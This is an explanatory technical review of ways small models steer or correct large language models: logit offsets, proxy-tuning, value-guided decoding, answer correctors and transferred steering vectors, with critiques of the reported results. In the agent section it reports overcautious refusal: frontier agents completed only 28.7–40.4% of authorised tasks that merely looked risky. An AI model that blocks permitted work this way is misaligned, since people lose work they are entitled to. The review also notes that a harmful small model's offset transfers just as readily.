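In 2023 Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on large models from three families that newer ones have since replaced: Llama 1 (65 billion parameters), Llama 2 (70 billion) and Falcon (180 billion). In each family, two models with 7 billion parameters each supplied the offset. The test for each family used 256 everyday requests and 256 harder questions from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to find each answer satisfactory.

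Mitchell and colleagues set the small tuned model's score at 0 and the large tuned model's at 1. On this scale, adding the small pair's offset to the large untuned model achieved nearly 70% of the available improvement in factual accuracy, but a smaller share in helpfulness. Adding a large pair's offset to a small untuned model mainly improved helpfulness. They conclude that knowledge comes mostly from the scale of pretraining and helpfulness from the scale of fine-tuning. If so, a small pair's offset lacks some of what a large model gains from fine-tuning.

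GPT-4 was also an imperfect judge. On 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any factual error. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

An operator can also combine several offsets, because each is a separate term. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then varied the weight on each offset while the model was running. Changing the weights gave a smooth range of compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Moving from a 7-billion-parameter to a 70-billion-parameter untuned model improved results across the whole range.

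### Proxy-tuning, and how much of the gap it closed

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to standard benchmarks and called it proxy-tuning. For following general instructions, the small pair was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after Meta's chat training, and the large models were the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The paper also tested pairs specialised in programming, trivia and school mathematics. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, in percent.

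| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned, alone | 70B with offset | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, free answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
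| Python functions (code pair) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science code (code pair) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Trivia (trivia pair) | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics pair) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over the first five rows, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70-billion-parameter models, and 91% at 13 billion. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because an untuned model barely follows instructions and almost any tuned model does far better. By the same measure, using the 7-billion chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap at 70 billion. Measured from that small model, which the user already has, proxy-tuning closes 70% of the remaining gap on open-ended instructions but only 31% on mathematics and 27% on the multiple-choice questions.

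The results for code are weaker still. On the data-science problems, the 70-billion-parameter model with the offset did worse than the 7-billion-parameter code model alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. The method works best on trivia, where it closes nearly the whole gap. This fits the idea that the large model supplies the facts and the small pair supplies the form of the answer.

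The token-by-token analysis supports the same conclusion. In the 13-billion model, the offset changed the most likely token at only 14 to 25% of positions, mostly early in the answer. In equations, it raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.13 on the left-hand side, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.06 on the right, where it states the result. The offset can also make a very unlikely token the most likely one. For example, the mathematics pair had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and with the offset the large models did so in at least 99.7% of cases.

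Applying the offset to only the first few tokens had limited effect because the untuned model tended to fall back into endless repetition. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2 made answers to the misleading questions steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline above 0.4 to more frequent refusals, so a high truthfulness score at large $\alpha$ may partly reflect those refusals.

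All three models have to process every token. Run one after another, they took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 times as long as a 70-billion-parameter one. Running them in parallel removed most of the delay but needed three processors instead of one. Mitchell and colleagues made generation more efficient by having the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two models then check in a single pass. On the Reddit questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The 70-billion-parameter chat model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second.

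### Training the small model with the sum in view

Proxy-tuning trains the small model as if it were going to work alone. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, published in November 2025, consider this its main weakness. An earlier method, Consistent Proxy Tuning, instead computes the training loss on the combined scores:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(s_{\text{tuned}}(x) + \alpha\left[s_{\text{large}}(x) - s_{\text{untuned}}(x)\right],\; y\right)$$

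Here each $s$ is a model's list of logits, $y$ is the correct answer, and training adjusts only the small tuned model. The small model can then learn what the large model lacks, much as in the auxiliary tuning that Zeldes and colleagues introduced in 2020. But every training example requires a query to the large model, which is expensive if a company charges per query.

Xie and colleagues replace most of those queries with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values for new inputs from similar inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They query the large model on roughly 1% of the training data, choosing examples whose embeddings and small-model outputs both differ from those already chosen. During training, the software uses the Gaussian process's predictions and queries the large model only when the uncertainty is high. After training, the system uses the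 large model itself to answer questions. The table gives average accuracy on 11 sets of classification and question-answering tasks.

| Large model (small model) | Large, untuned | Small, fully tuned | Proxy-tuning | Xie and colleagues | Large, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (7B) | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (7B v0.1) | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
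| Qwen3 14B (8B) | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (14B) | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

Plain proxy-tuning did worse than the fully tuned small model in all four cases, and for Qwen3 it did worse than the large model on its own. Training on the combined scores removed most of this shortfall, using 1.4 to 1.6% of the queries that Consistent Proxy Tuning needs. But it beat the small tuned model by at most 1.7 points, and with Mistral it did slightly worse. For narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples, there is little reason to run the large model.

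It is also unclear how much information about the large model the training needs. On one grammar dataset, Xie and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to only 2 of 8,551 examples and still got good results. They suggest that errors in the Gaussian process's predictions act as useful noise. Alternatively, most of the benefit may come from training on a sum of some kind, with the large model's exact predictions mattering less.

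*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the Residual Alignment Model, which uses a single small model $Q$ as the correction:

$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\; Q(y \mid x)$$

Training raises the probability that $Q$ gives to good answers and, with a small weight, lowers the probability it gives to the large model's typical answers. With human preference data, the preferred answers serve as the good ones and the rejected answers replace the large model's, so training does not require the large model. During generation, the large model produces several candidates for each token, and the software picks one at random with probabilities weighted by $Q$.

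The mathematics is less rigorous than the paper implies. Training minimises a lower bound on the true loss, which doesn't guarantee that the loss itself falls. The paper also treats the token-by-token version as equivalent to the whole-answer formula, but the token-by-token version generally omits the same factor for future text that emulated fine-tuning omits. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

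The experiments paired a 1-billion-parameter corrector with Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter one with Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers first fine-tuned the large models briefly, on thousands of examples, so that they would end their answers properly. GPT-4 then compared the large models' summaries with human-written ones, adjusting for length. The corrector raised Llama's win rate from 65.7% to 70.2%, about the same as the 70.1% from full fine-tuning. It raised Qwen's from 59.8% to 61.9%, well short of the 66.9% from full fine-tuning. With only 300 test examples, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. On preference data, correctors with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters performed similarly, which suggests that size matters little for this kind of correction. Because the corrector only chooses among the large model's proposals,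 it can't introduce an unusual format, as proxy-tuning did with the hash signs.

### Models that divide text differently

Adding logits token by token requires the models to share a vocabulary. Even models in the same family can have different vocabularies, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 do. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) avoids the problem by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. The paper's software finds every valid sequence of tokens that could cover the text so far, groups the sequences by the byte that would come next, and adds up their probabilities. Every model then predicts from the same 256 possible bytes.

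This let Hayase and colleagues take an offset from the Allen Institute for AI's 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and add it to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On GSM8K, the untuned Llama scored 55.3% and the small tuned model 51.9%, but the combination reached 76.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the corresponding scores were 27.8%, 35.2% and 59.5%. The combination scored well above both models on each test, which is better evidence for the method than most of the Llama 2 results, and the two models had different developers and tokenizers. On open-ended instructions, the combination only matched the small tuned model, at 33.5%. Hayase and colleagues do not compare it with a directly tuned Llama, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned Llama it closed.

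Writing byte by byte is slower, because an English token averages about four and a half characters and so takes several steps instead of one. The conversion also works only for tokenizers built by merging frequent neighbouring symbols, though most current open models use that kind.

### Scoring candidate tokens with a value model

A small model can also guide the large one without predicting text. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a value model estimates, from the text so far, what score the finished answer will get. At each step the large model proposes its most likely next tokens, the value model scores the text with each one added, and the software adjusts the probabilities:

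$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \exp\left(\eta\, V(x, y_{\le t})\right)$$

Here $V$ is the estimated value and $\eta$ is the strength of the guidance. In principle, the value model supplies the estimate of future text that emulated fine-tuning omits, but it must score each candidate separately. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the language model, guiding every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation.

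Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, released in February 2026, reduce the cost by guiding only some tokens. They choose positions by entropy, which measures how widely the large model spreads its probability:

$$E_t = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

The value model guides the large model only when $E_t$ exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. Choosing positions by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, guiding only the start of the answer, or using the large model's attention patterns.

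Hu and colleagues also changed how the value model is trained. Earlier methods trained it to predict the final score from every point in the answer, and its estimates became nearly constant after the first few tokens. The new method requires only that the average of its estimates match the final score. To test this change, they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into ordinary answers. With the old training, the value model's estimates changed sharply when the phrase came first but only slightly when it came later. With the new training, the estimates fell wherever the phrase appeared. However, matching the average does not force each estimate to equal the expected final score, so the formula's theoretical justification holds only loosely.

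Guiding between 20 and 80% of tokens gave the best results, and harmful requests needed more guidance than ordinary ones. The table shows GPT-4o's scores out of 10, on 100 examples per test. The value model in these tests was the same size as the language model.

| Model and test | Untuned | Every token guided | Selected tokens guided | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
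| Qwen3 1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3 4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Guiding selected tokens did about as well as guiding all of them. With Qwen3, selective guidance matched or beat the developer's tuned version, but with Llama it fell well short. Hu and colleagues attribute the Llama result to the untuned models, which often repeat themselves or copy the prompt, leaving few good candidates to choose from. Stronger guidance at every token sometimes made the answers worse, which they attribute to noise in the value model and conflict with the language model's preferences.

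In tests of smaller guides, a 4-billion-parameter value model guided Qwen3 8B and 14B, and a 3-billion one guided Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment reportedly remained high, and the best share of guided tokens was often even lower than with equal-sized models. That would make sense if a smaller value model is less accurate and does more harm when it intervenes too often. The large models were only two to three and a half times the size of their guides, so the results provide little evidence about much wider gaps. The main evaluation also used a reward model from the same series as the one used to train the value models, which could favour the method, though GPT-4o's scores on the equal-sized pairs followed similar trends.

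Choosing positions by entropy leaves errors uncorrected when the large model is confident in them. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large model's entropy is about 0.83 (with natural logarithms), below the usual threshold, so the software would leave the model's scores unchanged even though the model has a 67% chance of giving the year. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects on what follows.

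### What the offset does with errors

Subtraction removes an error that both small models share equally, but errors introduced during fine-tuning remain in the offset. Suppose the large model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.95, and fine-tuning has raised the small model's logit for the wrong answer by 3 relative to the right one. Adding that offset reduces the large model's probability of the right answer to 0.49. The formula does not account for the large model's answer being better supported.

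A pair of small models can improve a larger one even when both get most answers wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about recent events, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. They then added the difference between the trained and untrained models' scores to the scores of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically significant but small, given that the articles had been chosen to match the test questions.

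Very unlikely tokens cause a separate problem. A small model may give a token a probability of one in a million when one in ten thousand would be more accurate, and dividing by that underestimate can boost the token's score far too much. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio between the large and small untuned models' probabilities for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions increased them to about 0.35, so the safeguard had no clear benefit.

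The arithmetic is also indifferent to what the small model has learned, and it works equally well when that model is harmful.

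## Rewriting the large model's answers with a small corrector

After the large model answers a question, a small corrector takes the question and answer as input and writes a revision, which the user receives instead of the original answer. This requires only the large model's finished text, whereas adding offsets to token scores requires access to its logits at every step. The corrector does not change the large model's weights or hidden states, and the large model receives the revision as input only if the conversation continues.

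### Why correcting may be easier than answering

The idea goes back at least to 2022, when Welleck and colleagues trained a separate model to improve another model's drafts. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), that corrector could also improve a larger model's drafts about as well as a newly trained corrector could.

In 2024 Ji, Chen and colleagues, in *Aligner*, proposed a simple training recipe. Each example is a triple of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. The corrector $\mu$, with weights $\phi$, learns to write the correction:

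$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the prompt. To justify it, Ji and colleagues consider the large model $\pi$ and the corrector as one system. The probability that the system produces $y_c$ is a sum over every answer $y_k$ the large model might give, so it is at least as large as any single term:

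$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_k \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\, \pi(y_k \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\, \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms shows that the system's loss is at most the corrector's loss plus a term that depends only on the large model. Training the corrector lowers this upper bound, but the bound can be far above the true loss. Suppose the large model gives $y_o$ a probability of 0.001, and the corrector gives $y_c$ a probability of 0.5 whatever answer it is given. The bound is then 7.6, but the true loss is only 0.7. The inequality therefore guarantees little for a large model that would rarely write the answers in the training data.

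The practical argument for a corrector is that it can copy most of the original answer and learn only what to change. To encourage this, Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to reproduce the original answer unchanged, and they found that this warm-up improved the final results. They also found a direction in the corrector's hidden states that controls how much it rewrites. Moving the hidden states along that direction changed the output from near-copies to heavy revisions.

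This argument is most convincing when the fault is visible in the text, as with an insult or a grammatical mistake. But a wrong step in a proof can look just like a right one, and finding it may take as much skill as solving the problem.

### A 250-million-parameter corrector for a 62-billion-parameter model

*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) describes LMCor, a corrector for tasks with plenty of training examples. A large model generated five candidate outputs for each input. The large model was Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, except in translation, where it was XGLM, with 2.9 billion. The corrector, a T5 model with 250 million parameters, was trained to produce the reference output from the input and all five candidates. It could pick one candidate, combine parts of several or make its own edits.

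| Task (measure) | Large model alone | Small model fine-tuned alone | Large model with corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Describing restaurants from data (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Summarising news in a sentence (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

All four scores measure agreement with reference texts, and there was no human evaluation. The corrector improved on the large model by as much as 10.5 points. But the same small model, fine-tuned to do the task without any candidate answers, beat the large model on three of the four tasks. The full system scored at most 3.1 points higher than that small model, and half a point lower on news summaries. Vernikos and colleagues suspect that PaLM's poor summaries acted as noise.

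When applied without retraining to PaLM models of other sizes, the grammar corrector raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 48.6 to 61.9 but lowered the 540-billion-parameter model's from 65.4 to 65.2, or to 63.6 when the corrector was given only one candidate. Correction narrowed the gap between the two models from almost 17 points to about 3, so the corrector seems to pull answers towards its own level, which hurts a large model already above it. A bigger corrector also gained less from the large model. At 11 billion parameters, the corrector beat the same model fine-tuned alone by only 0.5 points, compared with 3 points at 250 million.

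### Aligner: one corrector for eleven models

To improve general helpfulness and safety, Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 triples. They applied each corrector, without retraining, to eleven large models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B chat. The original answers in the triples came from open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote more than half of the corrections, and human annotators wrote about a third. So when a corrector improves GPT-4's answers, it is partly imitating how GPT-4 itself edits when told to.

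Their percentages are net win rates:

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{draws} + \text{losses}}$$

In one comparison, 354 wins, 55 draws and 290 losses give a gain of 9.2%. A 20% gain in harmlessness means that the corrected answer won 20 more comparisons in every 100 than it lost, not that it was 20% less harmful. GPT-4 judged the answers first, under instructions to avoid ties where possible, and annotators checked its judgements. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector on two sets of 700 harmful or sensitive questions.

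| Large model | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | HarmfulQA: helpful | HarmfulQA: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 | +25.8 | +16.3 | +28.0 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4 | +30.3 | +69.4 | +42.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | +34.9 | +47.0 | +38.2 | +70.7 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | +5.2 | +2.4 | −6.6 | +4.1 |
| Average of all eleven | +27.6 | +21.2 | +16.1 | +26.4 |

Averaged over the two sets, helpfulness was 21.9% and harmlessness was 23.8%. The 68.9% for helpfulness in the paper's abstract matches the average on two other tests, of empathetic replies and dialogue summaries. With 700 questions, the standard error can reach 3.8 points, so the results for Llama 2 70B chat, which Meta had already trained heavily for safety, show no clear benefit. The size of the corrector made little difference. On the same two sets, the smallest corrector averaged 17.9% for helpfulness and 21.6% for harmlessness,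 while the largest averaged 20.2% and 26.0%.

Some of the gain may come from length. Corrected answers were 61% longer than the originals for GPT-4 and more than three times as long for Claude 2, which had the largest gains in helpfulness. GPT-4 often refused in a single sentence, and the corrector added an explanation or a warning. Length can't explain all of the gain, because Alpaca's answers improved greatly without getting longer. In a blind evaluation of the 2-billion-parameter corrector, human judges also preferred the corrected answers, with net win rates within 4 points of those GPT-4 gave as a judge.

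Asking the large model to revise its own answer is cheaper because it needs no corrector. With a self-critique prompt, GPT-4 raised the helpfulness of its answers by 26.6%, while the 7-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 17.5%. The corrector did better on harmlessness, raising it by 26.9%, compared with 15.3% for self-critique.

On tasks that depend on ability, the corrector barely improved a strong model. The 7-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4's score by 0.1% on the MATH benchmark and 0.7% on MMLU, and lowered its reliability on a test of common misconceptions by 1.2%. Ji and colleagues think the corrector tends to copy the original answer when a question is unlike its training data. That would explain why it does little damage on problems it couldn't solve, and why it helps so little.

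### Correcting each sentence before the next one

Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, moved the correction inside the writing process. The large model writes one sentence. The corrector reads the question, the text so far and the new sentence, then copies or rewrites that sentence. The large model continues from the corrected text, and the cycle repeats. The training loss has the same form as before, with a sentence in place of the whole answer:

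$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(s_c \mid s_o, x, p)\right]$$

Here $s_o$ is the original sentence, $s_c$ the corrected one and $p$ the text so far. Three large models, including GPT-4, wrote the corrections following the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good".

The large model's weights still do not change, but its hidden states do, because every later sentence depends on the corrected text. In an algebra example from Lou and colleagues, the large model misstates the rule for the sum of a quadratic equation's roots and ends with the answer 10. After the corrector fixes the rule, the large model does the rest of the algebra and gets the right answer, 154. A bad correction would affect later sentences in the same way.

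Lou and colleagues report gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness from using a 2-billion-parameter corrector with Llama 2 70B chat. GPT-4 judged these by comparing each corrected answer with the original. They call the measure a win rate, but it is probably wins minus losses, as in Aligner, because their chart includes negative values. If there were no ties, 41.2% would mean winning about 71% of comparisons and losing 29%. Both figures are the best results across different numbers of correction rounds, and elsewhere in the text they give a maximum of 76.1% for helpfulness without explaining the difference. They also give no score for the 2-billion-parameter model answering alone, which was an informative comparison for LMCor.

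Scores rose with the number of rounds at first, but this is weak evidence that more correction helps. Each round adds only one sentence, so the answer is still short after a few rounds, and Lou and colleagues attribute the low early helpfulness scores to length. In a variant that completed the answer after the last correction, a single round gave 80% of the maximum win rate for helpfulness. With many rounds, helpfulness declined because the answers became wordy, while harmlessness kept rising.

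The results on mathematics are easier to interpret because they measure accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 3.5 points. A 70-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds and 4.1 after 20, so most of the ability seems to have come from the model being corrected. The corrector's size mattered more when the target was the smaller Llama 3 8B, where a 2-billion-parameter corrector added 6.1 points and an 8-billion-parameter one added 11.3. Lou and colleagues also ran Aligner and proxy-tuning on the same task with Llama 3 70B, and sentence-by-sentence correction beat both at every corrector size. A 2-billion-parameter version roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter Aligner. Lou and colleagues still expect small correctors to struggle with very difficult questions unlike their training data.

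### Correcting an agent's reasoning before it acts

Newer work applies correctors to agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents can tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%.

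Yang and colleagues then trained a small corrector that revises the agent's written reasoning just before each action, using the record of events so far. The large model reads the revised reasoning and chooses the action itself. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, the completion rate for authorised tasks that looked risky rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points and improved in all ten. The blocking rate for unauthorised actions that looked routine rose by an average of 5.4 points but fell in two. A corrector that only made agents more or less cautious would have improved one rate at the expense of the other. *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

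These scores are better evidence than a preference for one wording over another because they depend on what the agent did, but they come from automatic judges. Human and automatic scores were within one point of each other in 91.0% of helpfulness ratings and 96.7% of safety ratings. However, the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so one point can separate a pass from a failure. The same team built both the test and the corrector.

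### How often a corrector spoils a right answer

Whether a corrector improves accuracy depends on how good the original answers are. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) studies models that revise their own work, but its arithmetic applies to any corrector. If a share $a$ of the original answers is right, and the corrector repairs a share $R$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $H$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

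$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH$$

Suppose a corrector repairs a fraction $R = 30\%$ of the large model's wrong answers and spoils a fraction $H = 2\%$ of its right ones. The corrector raises accuracy by 14 points if the large model is right half the time, but lowers it by 0.4 points if the model is right 95% of the time. The break-even accuracy is $a = R/(R+H)$, here about 94%. The same corrector can therefore help one generation of large models and harm the next, much as LMCor helped the smaller PaLM models and slightly hurt the largest.

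Real rates of damage can be much higher than 2%. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives a corrector model a list of claims judged incorrect, along with relevant passages. In an evaluation of individual claims, the corrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect ones but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, correction would reduce the number of correct claims whenever more than about 71% were correct initially. This calculation overstates the harm if many of the lost claims were only left out, since an omission does not make an answer false.

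A reliable signal of which answers need changing would prevent most of this damage. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told models only whether their first answer was right. The models then kept 97 to 99.9% of their right answers, but weaker models had limited success fixing the wrong ones, even though they had been told which ones were wrong.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, use such a signal to decide which answers to correct. A router classifies each answer as one of six kinds of harm or as harmless, and harmless answers go to the user unchanged. The router and the correctors are small sets of extra weights attached to IBM's Granite 3.3 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They can reuse the computation the model has already done on the conversation, but only if they were trained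 on that same model. The router performed well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 80%. However, according to two other language models acting as judges, Granite models without the corrector training rewrote harmful answers about as well as the correctors did. Campbell and colleagues add that a corrector focused on one kind of harm may produce revisions that no longer answer the question.

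## Carrying steering vectors from a small model to a large one

A corrector has to run on every answer, but a steering vector requires the small model only while the vector is being made. The finished vector is a fixed list of numbers. Once someone has translated it into the large model's space, software adds it to the large model's hidden states as that model generates text.

### Building a vector and adding it

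The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in one behaviour, such as flattering the user. The software runs the model on both sets, records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt after some layer $l$, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x \in D_p} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_n|}\sum_{x \in D_n} h_l(x)$$

Here $D_p$ is the set with the behaviour and $D_n$ is the set without it. Features the two sets share, such as topic or format, cancel in the subtraction. Accidental differences remain, so carelessly chosen prompts give a vector for the wrong thing.

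To steer the model, the software takes a step of length $\alpha$ along the vector at every token position:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the behaviour less likely. Suppose the hidden states have two dimensions and average (4, 1) on the first set of prompts and (1, 2) on the second. Then $v$ is (3, −1), with a length of 3.16. Dividing $v$ by its length, multiplying by $\alpha = 2$ and adding the result to a hidden state of (2, 2) gives (3.90, 1.37).

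### Fitting a map between two models

Bello and colleagues worked with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024. The smaller model's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584, so a vector from one cannot even be added to the other. To connect them, Bello and colleagues ran both models on the same ten million tokens of general text. Because the models share a tokenizer, every token position gives a pair of hidden states, and training looks for the matrix $A$ and offset $p$ that best predict one from the other:

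$$\min_{A,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \| A\, h_{\text{small}}(x) + p - h_{\text{large}}(x) \| \,\right]$$

The matrix has about 8.3 million entries. Each coordinate of the large model's state depends on 2,304 weights and an offset, so a unique fit requires at least 2,305 independent positions. With fewer, many maps would fit perfectly, and most would fail on new text. Ten million tokens is far more than that minimum. A typical training run took 200 minutes on one machine.

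Bello and colleagues say they match layers at a similar relative depth, but the maps they list connect layer 20 in one model to layer 20 in the other. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model, which has 26 layers, and about halfway through the larger one, which has 42.

### The transferability hypothesis

In June 2025 Bello and colleagues proposed the Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis. It holds that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, there is an affine map and a pair of layers for which

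$$h_{\text{large}}(x) \approx A\, h_{\text{small}}(x) + p$$

on all inputs like the training data. They deliberately leave open how close the approximation has to be. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and the more useful question is whether a particular map is good enough for a particular job.

Their argument starts from features, meaning properties of the text such as "this is French" or "a dog has come up". Suppose that training on the same data leads both models to the same features, and that each feature is a direction in some large universal space. Let the rows of $W$ be those directions, and let $c(x)$ list how strongly each feature is active on input $x$. Each model then keeps its own compressed version of the sum:

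$$h_{\text{small}} = P_S^\top W^\top c(x) + b_S, \qquad h_{\text{large}} = P_L^\top W^\top c(x) + b_L$$

Undoing the small model's compression and then applying the large model's gives $A = P_L^\top (P_S^\top)^{+}$ and $p = b_L - A\, b_S$. The superscript plus denotes the pseudo-inverse, which reverses a matrix as closely as possible.

The derivation holds only if the same features are active with the same strength in both models. The pseudo-inverse also recovers only what the small model kept, so mapped vectors can reach at most a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the 9B model's 3,584-dimensional space. If the large model represents a behaviour entirely in the other 1,280 dimensions, no vector mapped from the small model can produce it.

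To support the argument, Bello and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into features, each with its own direction. They took 16,384 feature directions from each Gemma model and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's directions to the 2B model's. The total error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) was about 114, far below the error for random matrices, and they call this strong evidence.

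It looks much weaker on closer inspection. The fit pairs feature 1 with feature 1, feature 2 with feature 2 and so on, although separate training runs number their features arbitrarily. If each direction has length 1, as is standard for these autoencoders, the whole 2B list has a total size of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Predicting it from an unrelated list with 3,584 columns would leave an error of

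$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - 3{,}584/16{,}384} \approx 113$$

which is almost exactly what they found. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. The case for the hypothesis therefore rests on the steering experiments.

### The offset should cancel

An affine map carries hidden states, but a steering vector is a difference between hidden states. If $m_p$ and $m_n$ are the small model's average states on the two sets of prompts, and the map is exact, the large model's steering vector is

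$$(A\, m_p + p) - (A\, m_n + p) = A\,(m_p - m_n) = A\, v$$

The offset $p$ cancels, so the mapped vector should be $A v$, but Bello and colleagues' paper gives it as $A v + p$.

The earlier example shows how adding $p$ can distort the steering vector. Suppose the large model has three dimensions, $A$ copies the small model's two coordinates and adds their sum as a third, and $p$ is (0, 0, 6). The large model's averages are then (4, 1, 11) and (1, 2, 9), and their difference is (3, −1, 2), which is $A v$. Adding $p$ to this difference gives (3, −1, 8), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.81 with the correct vector (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). Swapping the two sets of prompts should reverse the vector, but with $p$ added the result is (−3, 1, 4), which has a cosine of 0.50 with the first result. The direction also depends on the length of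 $v$. If $v$ is scaled to length 1 before it is mapped, the cosine with the correct direction falls from 0.81 to 0.65.

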